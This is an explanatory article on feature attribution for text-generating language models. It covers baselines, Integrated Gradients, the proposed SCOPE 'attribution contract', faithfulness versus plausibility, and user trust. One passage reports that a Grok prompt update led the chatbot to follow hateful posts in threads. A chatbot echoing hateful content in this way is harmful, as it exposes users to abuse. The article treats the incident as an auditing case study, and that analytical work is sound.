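# Feature attribution for generative language models: what an attribution should guarantee and how the guarantee is formalised and tested

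## What does feature attribution claim to tell, and why is generated text a harder case?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input an attribution score, a number that represents how much that part contributed to the output. The approach was developed mainly for classifiers, which take an input and return a score for each label on a fixed list. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models that generate text, where it is harder to say what the scores mean.

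### One input, one output

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative takes a review $x$ and returns a number $f(x)$ for "positive". An attribution method takes the model and the review and returns one score for each word. In "dull plot, superb acting", one would expect a positive score for "superb" and a negative one for "dull", since negative scores mark the parts of the input that pushed the output down. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, describe the task as distributing credit or blame for one prediction. Scores for one review therefore don't show how the model handles reviews in general.

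In a language model the parts of the input are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an embedding, a long list of numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, where each token's numbers pick up information from the tokens before it. At the end the model returns one raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

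$$p(w) = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Here $\ell_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the full construction in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. They also note that gradient methods produce a score for every entry of every embedding, so the analyst has to combine these into one score per token.

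One must also choose the number $f(x)$ that the attribution explains, called the explained quantity. Common choices are a token's logit, its probability, and its log-probability, which is zero when the token is certain and more negative the less likely it is. The choice can change whether an input word appears to help or hurt, because a word can raise a token's logit but lower its probability if it raises the logits of other tokens more. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), the scores from three gradient-based methods explain the logit of the next word, while the scores from deleting input explain its probability. A comparison of these scores therefore reflects the difference in explained quantity as well as the difference in method.

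Attribution also requires a comparison. Saying that a word added 2 to a logit implies something about what the logit would be without that word, but a language model has no input that means "nothing here". Analysts therefore pick a baseline, a reference input that stands for absence, such as an all-zero embedding, a mask token or an empty prompt.

Sarpong and Commey use a toy model to show how attribution depends on the baseline. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and let the input be (1, 1), so that the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), neither feature raises the output without the other, and an even split gives each of them ½. Against the baseline (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change, so the second gets all the credit. Both attributions are correct, and they differ only because the baseline does, since the model, input and output are the same in both cases.

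### Four families of method

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when each input number changes slightly. They need little computation, often a single backward pass through the network. But the rate of change can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even if the feature contributed a lot to the output.

Path-integral methods address this by adding up gradients at many points between the baseline and the actual input. Integrated Gradients, the best known, uses points along a straight line, typically in 20 to 300 steps.

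Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace part of the input, run the model again and record how much the output changes, all without using gradients.

Shapley methods come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the features could be added, so a feature that matters only in combination with others still gets some credit. The exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. Most prompts have more tokens than that, so practical versions rely on sampling.

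The families often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 (1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically). They argue that every method makes assumptions about baselines, paths or ways of removing a feature, and that much of the disagreement comes from these assumptions rather than from the model. This is plainly true of the toy product above, but it is little help to someone who has to make a decision from two different heat maps of the same document.

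### Each generated token is an output and then an input

Language models are usually autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time and add each new token to the input for the next step. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that each step classifies the growing input, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. Any method for explaining classifiers can therefore explain any single step.

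Suppose the prompt, the text given to the model before it generates anything, is "The capital of France is", and the model continues with "Paris, on the Seine". Treating each word and the comma as one token, the run goes like this:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of France is | Paris |
| 2 | The capital of France is Paris | , |
| 3 | The capital of France is Paris, | on |
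| 4 | The capital of France is Paris, on | the |
| 5 | The capital of France is Paris, on the | Seine |

"Paris" is the output of step 1 and part of the input at every later step. The generated prefix is the sequence of tokens the model has already produced, which it reads when predicting the next one. By step 5 the prefix is nearly as long as the prompt.

The mathematics has the same shape. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the generated prefix before it. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

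$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If "Paris" has probability 0.8 and the comma after it has probability 0.5 given "Paris", the two together have probability 0.4. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities, about −0.22 and −0.69, add up to about −0.92. This decomposition is exact. The difficulty is that "Paris" is the token to explain in its own term and part of the explanation in the later terms.

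So "why did the model write *Seine*?" is not yet a question that a method can answer. It could mean any of these:

- Which tokens, out of everything in the input at step 5, helped to predict "Seine"? "Paris" may well take most of the credit, and rightly.
- Given that "Paris, on the" is already there, which words of the prompt helped? Now "Paris" stays in the input at its actual value, but cannot receive any credit.
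- How much did "France" contribute by way of "Paris"? With "Italy" in the prompt the model would probably have written "Rome", and no Seine would have followed. A calculation that keeps "Paris" in place misses this route entirely.

One can also explain the whole continuation instead of its last word. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does this by attributing the summed log-probability above to the input tokens alone.

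Measurements show the difference between these questions. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a small public model as it answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. Both the prompt and the generated prefix could receive credit. The prefix received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the user's question 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens. Someone who wants to know what the question contributed to the answer therefore gets an attribution that gives slightly more credit to the answer's own earlier tokens than to the question. The test covered one method and one model with very short answers, so the exact split may not carry over to other settings. Nguyen proposes stating in advance which question the attribution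 is meant to answer, in an "attribution contract".

Existing methods often handle generated text in ways the user cannot see. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes a procedure that computes scores at each generation step, averages them over all steps, and discards any credit assigned to generated tokens. The methods appendix discloses this, but a user who sees only the finished heat map cannot tell how much credit the procedure discarded, or whether an important word mattered a lot at one step and not at all at the others.

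The text on the screen is also usually one of many that the model could have produced. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 different answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions. For each answer, they computed how strongly the model's internal features at the prompt's tokens promoted it. The attribution patterns were sometimes quite different for answers with similar meanings, and sometimes similar for answers with different meanings. An explanation of one wording may therefore not hold for a paraphrase that the model could just as well have written.

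### A convincing map need not be a faithful one

Even when the question is settled, the scores can be wrong, and inspecting them is a poor way to tell. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

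A heat map for "Paris" that highlights "capital" and "France" looks right to anyone who knows some geography. But the model might have relied on "France" alone, and it would presumably also complete "The largest city of France is" with "Paris". A map that gives "capital" a heavy weight would look right whether or not the word affected the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases where someone acts on the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

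An explanation's usefulness to a reader is different from its faithfulness to the model, so a test of one does not measure the other. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The example is extreme, but I find no gap in the argument.

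They therefore advise against using human judgement to evaluate faithfulness, because people who could recognise the model's real process would not need the explanation.

They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so for some inputs it will depart from what the model does, and a determined critic can always find such an input. They prefer to judge faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Four years later, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) still found no agreed metric for faithfulness.

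### What a guarantee consists of

Jacovi and Goldberg describe heat maps as claims about which parts of the input matter more, and such claims can be tested. A guarantee for an attribution then has three parts: a stated question, a property the answer must have, and a check that the answer has that property.

For the first step of the example, the question might be how much each of the five prompt tokens contributes to the log-probability of "Paris", compared with a baseline of all-zero embeddings. The property might be completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the explained quantity minus its value at the baseline. The check is to run the model on both inputs and compare the difference in log-probability with the sum of the scores. If the log-probability is −0.2 with the real prompt and −9.2 at the baseline, the scores should sum to 9.0. If they sum to 7.5, the method has failed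 to account for 1.5.

Scores can add up to the correct total even when they are assigned to the wrong tokens. For example, swapping the scores of "France" and "of" leaves the sum unchanged. Ruling out such errors requires another property and another check, such as deleting the high-scoring tokens to see whether the output changes.

People who debug false summaries need all three parts. A study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, published in October 2025, found at least one significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. Sourcing was the most common cause, at 31%, according to Winslow in *Major Study Finds High Levels of Mistakes in AI-Generated News Summaries*. In a preliminary ruling in June 2026, the Munich Regional Court held Google liable for false statements in its AI-written search summaries, according to Voitl and Roth (2026) in *Frame-Checking Generative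 AI's Role in Transmitting News*.

Nguyen describes how such debugging goes wrong. A summary contains a fact that does not appear in the source document. The engineer runs an attribution method on the document and the summary so far, and finds most of the credit on the summary's own preceding words. Even if the scores satisfy completeness perfectly, they don't justify the natural conclusion that the document had nothing to do with the error. They show which tokens helped to predict the next one, whereas the engineer wanted to know which passage of the document, if any, caused the error. Answering that question requires a calculation that keeps the partial summary in place and gives credit only to the document. The choice of calculation affects the repair, since the first points to the way the model generates text and the second to a passage in the source.

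Auditors of harmful outputs face the same problem. On July 7, 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, brought back a set of outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The Grok team said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the instructions responsible (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is perturbation-based attribution with lines of the prompt as the features. The team blamed three lines: one about not fearing to offend, one about matching the tone and context of a post, and one about replying like a human and staying engaging.

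The quoted explanation does not specify what quantity it explains or how large any line's effect was, so outsiders cannot check the finding. Even a score for the line about tone would not be enough on its own, because the line's effect depended on what earlier posts in the thread contained. According to the team, it led Grok to follow those posts, including hateful ones. A score averaged over mostly harmless threads could have made the line look harmless.

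## What must be stated before an attribution score means anything?

The Grok team named three lines of a prompt but did not say what quantity it had measured, so nobody outside the team could repeat the test. Nguyen's attribution contract lists what to state alongside an attribution so that readers know which question it answers. Nguyen published the proposal in May 2026 and added experiments in a later revision.

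The contract is a tuple (an ordered list) of five entries:

$$\mathcal{A} = (S, C, O, P, E)$$

- $S$, the score, is the explained quantity, such as a token's logit or log-probability.
- $C$, the conditioning, names what the method holds fixed. These tokens stay in the model's input at their actual values, and the method never varies them.
- $O$ is the output to explain, which may be one token, a passage or the whole answer.
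- $P$ is the process that generates the text, such as writing one token after another.
- $E$ is the set of eligible features, the inputs that may receive credit.

The initials spell SCOPE. Writing out the list adds little for a film-review classifier, because the classifier has one output and every word of the review is eligible.

$C$ and $E$ are separate choices because a method can deny a token credit in more than one way. It can hold the token fixed, or it can vary the token along with everything else and discard its score afterwards, as the step-averaging procedure described in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* does. In the toy product, let one factor stand for the prompt and the other for the generated prefix, both equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. If both factors vary, each gets ½, and discarding the prefix's half leaves half of the output unexplained. If the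 method holds the prefix at 1, the prompt gets the full 1.

### One translation, three contracts

Nguyen's main example is a model that receives the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and writes "Le chien est noir." Nguyen sets out three contracts for autoregressive models, and "noir" has a different explanation under each.

| Contract | Explained quantity | Held fixed | Eligible features |
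|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $\log p(\text{noir} \mid \text{prompt, Le chien est})$ | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned | $\log p(\text{noir} \mid \text{prompt, Le chien est})$ | "Le chien est" | prompt |
| Span-level | $\log p(\text{Le chien est noir} \mid \text{prompt})$ | the generated sentence | prompt |

Under the local contract, Integrated Gradients assigns most of the credit to "Le chien est". This correctly identifies what helped the model predict its next token, since those three words limit it to what can follow "the dog is" in French. Under the prompt-conditioned contract, the same method on the same sentence assigns most of the credit to "black".

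The formula for Integrated Gradients shows where the difference comes from. The score of an input number $x_i$, with baseline value $x'_i$, is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Holding the prefix fixed amounts to setting its baseline to its actual value. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for every number in the prefix, so the prefix gets no credit. The scores of the prompt tokens also change, because the method now takes the gradient for "black" with the prefix intact at every point, whereas under the local contract it takes the gradient at points where the prefix is partly erased along with everything else.

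Under the span-level contract, the method explains the whole sentence. It keeps the four French words fixed and computes their probability under altered prompts, without generating a new translation. The log-probability of the sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and Integrated Gradients preserves sums, so each prompt token's score for the sentence is the sum of its prompt-conditioned scores for the four words. Most of the score for "dog" comes from "chien", and most of the score for "black" comes from "noir".

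None of the three contracts traces the indirect influence of "dog" on the adjective through "chien". Had the prompt been about a table, the model would have written "La table est noire", with the feminine form, so "dog" is partly why the model wrote "noir" rather than "noire". The local contract credits this influence to "chien" without passing any of it back to "dog", while the other two keep "chien" in place whatever happens to "dog". Nguyen writes that the span-level sum includes such indirect influence, but the sum credits "dog" with making "chien" likely, not with the effect of "chien" on the adjective. Walker and Ewetz built their attribution graphs to pass credit back along routes like this one.

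Diffusion language models need different contracts because they refine a whole text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Nguyen gives the example of a model that fills the gap in "The capital of France is …" first with "city" and later with "Paris". One can explain an intermediate state such as "city", find the pass that contributed most to the choice of "Paris", or attribute the final text to the prompt. There is no total to divide among the passes, so Nguyen scores each pass by how much perturbing it changes the output's log-probability.

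### The self-attribution fallacy

The self-attribution fallacy, as Nguyen calls it, is treating credit on generated tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. An engineer commits it by finding that most of the credit for a false statement in a summary falls on the summary's own words and concluding that the source document wasn't to blame.

In an invented example, a document reports that Ana Ruiz chairs a company's board and that Marek Lind runs the company. The model's summary reads "The company's chief executive, Ana Ruiz". The engineer runs Integrated Gradients on "Ruiz", with every earlier token eligible for credit. Nearly all the credit goes to "Ana", because once the model has written "Ana", the surname is close to certain. This attribution is accurate for the prediction of "Ruiz", but it would be wrong to infer that the document played no part, since both halves of the name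 came from it.

The engineer's real question needs a different contract. The output is the whole false passage, "Ana Ruiz", so "Ana" now needs explaining too. The method holds fixed the summary before this passage, and only the document is eligible for attribution. The explained quantity is the log-probability of the two words given the document and the earlier summary.

Under this contract, the total of the scores matters as much as the heat map. If completeness holds, the total is the passage's log-probability with the real document minus its log-probability with the baseline document. If those are −0.5 and −14, the total is 13.5 and the document plainly matters. If they are −0.5 and −0.9, the total is only 0.4. The model would have written the name almost as readily without the document, so the engineer should look at the earlier summary or at what the model learned in training. A heat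 map that always colours its highest-scoring word the same dark red looks the same in both cases. A small total can also hide large positive and negative scores that cancel, so the engineer has to look at both the total and the map.

Even this contract can miss an earlier cause. If the summary's opening sentence had already called Ruiz the chief executive, the later error may follow from that earlier error, which the method holds fixed.

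### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen also measured the effect of these choices by running the test on 120 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and it always generated the most probable next token. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to attribute the logit of the generated token, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline. To check the code, Nguyen also ran it on a linear model, where the correct scores are easy to calculate, and the results matched them to within one part in 100,000.

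The split of credit in that test shows a gap in the three contracts above, which all treat "the prompt" as one thing. The template's formatting tokens hold about half of the credit that does not go to the generated prefix. Someone who wants to know which words of the question mattered therefore has to make the template and the system prompt ineligible for credit as well.

Making the prefix ineligible also reordered the inputs, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one. Deleting the prefix's scores from the finished map would have kept the prompt tokens in the same order, so a user can't get from one contract to the other by deleting scores.

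The explained quantity mattered at least as much. Attributions for the logit, log-probability and probability of the same token had rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 with one another. For comparison, the median rank correlation between different methods in Krishna and colleagues' study was below 0.5, though on other models and tasks.

This is surprising at first, because a token's probability rises whenever its log-probability rises. Such a change of scale is monotone: it never alters which of two outputs is larger. For some methods it does leave the ranking alone. If one deletes a single token at a time, the deletion that leaves the lowest log-probability also leaves the lowest probability. A gradient at a single point is safe too, since the gradient of $p$ is the gradient of $\log p$ multiplied by $p$, and this multiplies every input's gradient by the same number. But Integrated Gradients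 adds up gradients from many points, and $p$ differs from point to point:

$$\phi_i^{\text{prob}} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 p(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Here $p(\alpha)$ is the target's probability at each point on the path. The model usually gives the target almost no probability near the baseline, so an input's effect there contributes little to the probability version.

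Suppose that "black" raises the log-probability of "noir" from −5.1 to −2.1 in the first half of the path, and "French" raises it from −2.1 to −0.1 in the second half. The probability then rises from 0.006 to 0.12 in the first half and to 0.90 in the second.

| Input | Credit in log-probability | Credit in probability |
|---|---|---|
| black | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| French | 2.0 | 0.78 |

"Black" ranks first in one column and a distant second in the other, although the model, path and baseline are the same. Shapley values can change order for a similar reason, since they average a feature's contributions from many different starting levels.

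Going from the logit to the log-probability is a bigger change, and not a monotone one, because the log-probability also depends on every other token's logit:

$$\log p(w) = \ell_w - \log \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$$

If an input adds 2 to every logit in the vocabulary, it gets a credit of 2 when we explain the logit of "noir" but none when we explain its log-probability, because it has not made "noir" any more likely. Nguyen's paper is inconsistent on this point, since its table of contracts lists log-probabilities while its main experiments attribute the logit. The two kinds of score have correlations of around 0.5, so the prefix's 29% of the credit and the question's 25% apply to logits and may not hold for the contracts in the table.

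It is also unclear how much of the reordering comes from the change of question, because some of it may be numerical error. Nguyen found that on OLMoE the scores violate completeness by a large and unstable margin when the model's choice of sub-networks changes along the path. Computing the scores for one contract twice, with different numbers of steps, would show how far below 1 the correlation falls when the question stays the same.

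Nguyen works at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, the other model in the paper's experiments. Nguyen also co-wrote the Steerling-8B paper. That interest has little bearing on the figures above, which come from a model built elsewhere.

### Which question does each tool answer?

Every attribution tool for generated text needs a rule that turns text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls this rule a scalarizer. Nguyen argues that many seemingly competing tools use different contracts, and sorts several of them by contract.

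Nguyen misclassifies Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, as local next-token attribution with the generated prefix eligible for attribution. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that fits the span-level contract, because users pick the features from the prompt and the explained quantity is the summed log-probability of the output string. Users can also supply a different explained quantity, such as the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of how uncertain they are).

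Miglani and colleagues' worked example shows how a sum over a passage can hide detail. The prompt is about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and they explain the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." They used sampling to compute Shapley values for each hobby separately. The last column is the sum of their unrounded scores for the three hobbies, excluding the other words of the continuation.

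| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

"Palm Coast" promotes golf and suppresses hiking more than any other feature does. These two effects cancel in the sum, so the city looks like the least important feature in the prompt. Miglani and colleagues describe the numbers as effects on the probability of each hobby, which can't be right because no feature can raise a probability by 1.08. The scores are presumably in log-probability, the quantity Captum usually explains, but a reader has to infer this from the size of one entry.

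Inseq, a library that builds on Captum, can measure several different things depending on its settings. For models that read the source text and the partial output through separate components, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, describe a setting that includes or excludes the generated prefix. They recommend including it in most cases, and excluding it for purposes such as matching the words of a translation to those of the original. Users can also choose which quantity to explain from a list or define their own.

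One of their examples shows how much can depend on whether the prefix is eligible. A model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", where "zijn" means "his". Among the English words, "her" has the highest score for "zijn", at 0.21, and "teacher" has only 0.03. An analyst who looked at the source text alone would conclude that the model had relied on the word it got wrong. With the prefix eligible, "leraar", the Dutch word for a male teacher, scores 0.13, so the model may well have chosen the gender two words earlier. The 0.21 also doesn't show whether "her" made "zijn" more or less likely, because in their bias analyses Sarti and colleagues combine each token's many numbers into a length, which is never negative.

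Contrastive explanation changes the explained quantity so that it names an alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, start from the observation that ordinary maps often give the most credit to whichever token comes just before the prediction. For "Can you stop the dog from", continued with "barking", that token is "from". It matters because it demands a verb ending in "-ing", but this is rarely what anyone wants to know. Yin and Neubig therefore attribute the difference between the model's output for the actual word and its output for a foil, a word it could have written instead:

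$$S = \ell_{\text{barking}} - \ell_{\text{crying}}$$

The credit goes to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking". Subtracting the foil's score also means the analyst no longer has to choose between logits and log-probabilities. The difference is the same for both, because the normalising sum over the vocabulary is identical for the two words and cancels.

The evidence that such explanations help people is modest. Yin and Neubig had ten graduate students in machine learning guess which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely. They guessed right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with a gradient-based map and 65.6% with its contrastive version. In the half of the cases where the model had preferred the wrong word, accuracy with the contrastive map was 52.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Those are the cases that someone debugging a model cares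 about. Yin and Neubig also checked whether the maps highlight the word that determines the correct grammatical form, such as the plural noun that requires "themselves". Contrastive maps did so more often, but the test assumes that the model relies on that word.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, vary the explained quantity further while leaving the rest of the contract alone. They consider how far a tiny nudge to one token's embedding can move $y$, the vector from which the model computes its logits. The Jacobian matrix $J_t$ holds the rates of change of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. Choosing a direction $v$ picks out the aspect of the prediction to explain:

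$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\mathsf{T}} J_t \rVert_2$$

If $v$ is the direction that raises the logit of a chosen word, the score shows what that logit is sensitive to. In one example, a small Llama model's prediction that a person is "liberal" depends on "Columbia" in the prompt, and its prediction of "conservative" depends on "the South".

A different $v$ covers the whole distribution over next tokens, which suits translation, where many wordings may be acceptable. Here a plain gradient fails. The standard measure of how far a distribution has moved, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead, which is available in closed form:

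$$F = W^{\mathsf{T}}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf{T}}\big)W$$

$W$ is the matrix that turns $y$ into logits, $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities, and $v$ is the direction of greatest curvature.

If $v$ is set to the direction of $y$ itself, the attribution explains the model's confidence. Doubling the length of $y$ doubles every logit, and doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the top token's probability from 67% to 87%. Liu and colleagues recommend this choice of $v$ for time series, where it shows which past values control the width of the forecast.

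They tested the scores by blanking out the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. The best of their three versions significantly outperformed the better of two established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of six models and two datasets. Oddly, in most cases the two versions that don't use the correct token did at least as well as the methods that target it. On one dataset with the smallest Llama model, the log-probability fell by an average of 1.32 for both, compared with 1.30 for the version that explains the correct token's logit and 0.26 when tokens were blanked out at random.

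This result seems to conflict with Nguyen's finding that changing the explained quantity changes the ranking of the inputs. Both can be true, because the blanking test depends only on the top fifth of the ranking, whereas a rank correlation counts every position. The choice of explained quantity may matter less for finding the few tokens a prediction depends on than for ordering the rest.

### What a contract does not settle

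Nguyen concludes that these tools no longer conflict once their contracts are named. This is fair for tools with different contracts, such as a contrastive map and a map of the model's confidence, but methods with the same contract can still disagree, and one can be much worse. The two established methods in Liu and colleagues' paper both explain the correct token. In one test, Gemma-3 1B had to predict the last word of passages. Blanking out the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 0.69 on average, compared with 1.56 for the other method, which multiplies each embedding by its gradient, and 0.42 for random tokens.

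The contract supplies one of the three parts of a guarantee, the stated question. It guarantees nothing about the answer. Even a program that assigns random scores could have a contract that truthfully specifies the explained quantity, the eligible features and everything else in the tuple.

Nguyen's tuple also has no separate place for five choices that Sarpong and Commey say determine what an attribution means: the value function, the baseline, the path, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule some methods use for passing credit back through a network's layers. Holding a token fixed sets that token's baseline, but the contract doesn't specify what replaces the tokens that vary. If the baseline replaces "black" with "white" and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, the attribution explains why the model wrote "noir" rather than "blanc", and "dog" gets no credit because it never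 changes. If the baseline is an empty prompt, the attribution explains why the model wrote "noir" rather than anything at all. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching the Integrated Gradients baseline from all zeros to an average input changed the sign of most features' scores.

The path affects what the scores mean, although Nguyen treats it as a separate, computational matter. For the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0, Sarpong and Commey calculate that the path integral gives the feature a score of 0.993, which is the entire change in the output. The gradient at the input is 0.034. The path integral measures the feature's contribution, while the gradient measures the output's sensitivity to it, yet both fit the contract "explained quantity $f$, feature $x$ eligible, nothing held fixed".

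Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It overlaps with the contract less than one might expect:

| Checklist item | Counterpart in Nguyen's contract |
|---|---|
| Model, input and explained quantity | Explained quantity and output |
| What counts as a feature; how the display treats signs and scale | Eligible features; nothing on display |
| Baseline | Only for tokens held fixed |
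| Value function or distribution of perturbations | None |
| Path or sampling scheme | None |
| Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | None |
| Approximation error, samples, random seeds | None |
| Sanity checks, such as scrambling the model's weights | None |
| A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | None |
| Known failure modes that apply | None |

The checklist has no item for the generation process or for what the method holds fixed, so a study of generated text could comply with all ten items without making clear how it treated the generated prefix. Sarpong and Commey leave attribution for large language models as an open problem, and the first two difficulties they list are what counts as the prediction and what counts as a feature. Nguyen's tuple addresses both questions, so the checklist and the tuple work best together.

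A combined statement can be short. Sarpong and Commey's statement for an image classifier is a short paragraph that includes the number of steps (200) and the integration error (below 1%, measured against a run with ten times as many steps). For the translation, the statement might list the log-probability of "noir"; the four words of the English sentence as eligible for attribution, with the instruction, the formatting tokens and "Le chien est" held fixed; a model that writes its most probable token at each step; mask tokens as the baseline; a straight path with 200 steps; the completeness residual; and the result of a deletion test.

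With this information recorded, one can also investigate a disagreement between two methods. In Sarpong and Commey's procedure, one first confirms that both methods explain the same quantity over the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and then measures each method's approximation error. They count the methods as really disagreeing only if all of these match. For generated text, one would also compare what each method holds fixed.

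Neither list helps with choosing the contract, and the choice can be self-serving. A company that audits its own chatbot could make the user's message eligible and hold the system prompt fixed. Even if it disclosed this, used a sound method and passed every check, its own instructions would score exactly zero, whatever their effect on the output. Under that contract, the three lines that the team eventually blamed in the Grok case would have scored zero.

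## Do users understand the scores as the explainer intends?

If a company audits its chatbot with the system prompt held fixed, the prompt receives attribution scores of zero. A reader may take these zeros to mean that the company's instructions had no effect, even if the company fully discloses that the prompt was held fixed. It therefore matters what readers of a heat map believe the scores guarantee, as well as what the explainer intends.

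### Trust in a stated commitment

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people trust an AI model to do something in particular, such as classify correctly or treat two groups equally. A person has contractual trust in a model if they believe it can uphold a certain contract and accept the risk that it won't. The contract has to be explicit, because otherwise nobody can say what behaviour the person expects.

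A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a user's trust is warranted only if this ability causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded systems tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user will often be right. But the user would still trust the model if it got worse, so the trust is unwarranted. An experimenter can test for this by measuring the user's trust, making the model worse, and measuring the trust again. The drop indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

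Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues write about trust in models, but their definition and test also apply to attributions. An explainer can guarantee that the scores add up to a change in log-probability, but not that a local next-token attribution will reveal whether the source document caused an error. A user who relies on it for that has unwarranted trust, however accurate the scores are. To test a user's trust, one could replace the scores with random numbers and see whether the user becomes less confident in the map.

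*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that someone may believe a system will fulfil its contract for reasons unrelated to whether it can. Stating the contract is therefore not enough to make that trust appropriate.

### Highlights look like reasons

One source of misplaced belief is social attribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by intentions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, take the idea from research on how people explain each other's behaviour. People also attribute emotions and intentions to things without minds, as Heider and Simmel found in a 1944 experiment with moving shapes. A user who sees a translation model always use the masculine form of "doctor" may likewise conclude that the model believes all doctors are men.

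Highlighted text encourages this habit because people highlight for a purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two common readings. A reader may take the highlights as a summary that contains everything behind the decision, so the rest of the text doesn't matter, or as evidence for a decision the model reached from the whole text.

A sensitivity score does not by itself show where a model's answer came from. If a document gives a company's founding year twice, deleting one mention changes little because the other remains, so a method that deletes one word at a time gives both mentions a score near zero. A reader who takes a heat map of these scores as a summary of the answer's sources would wrongly conclude that the year came from somewhere else.

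Jacovi and Goldberg studied a different kind of highlight, produced by models with two components. A selector picks some words from the input, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted such highlights as faithful because the predictor provably uses no other words. But the selector may already have determined the decision when it picks the words. In one invented example, a film review mentions Iran and expresses disappointment at how short the film is. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", then passes on only "disappointed", which looks like a legitimate reason.

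The selector could even encode its own prediction in the positions of the highlights. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the pattern of highlighted positions, without the words. Its accuracy ranged from barely above chance to 69%, the latter on a set of film reviews where guessing would give 50%. They acknowledge that this shows only that the design does not prevent the predictor from using the pattern, not that the predictor did so.

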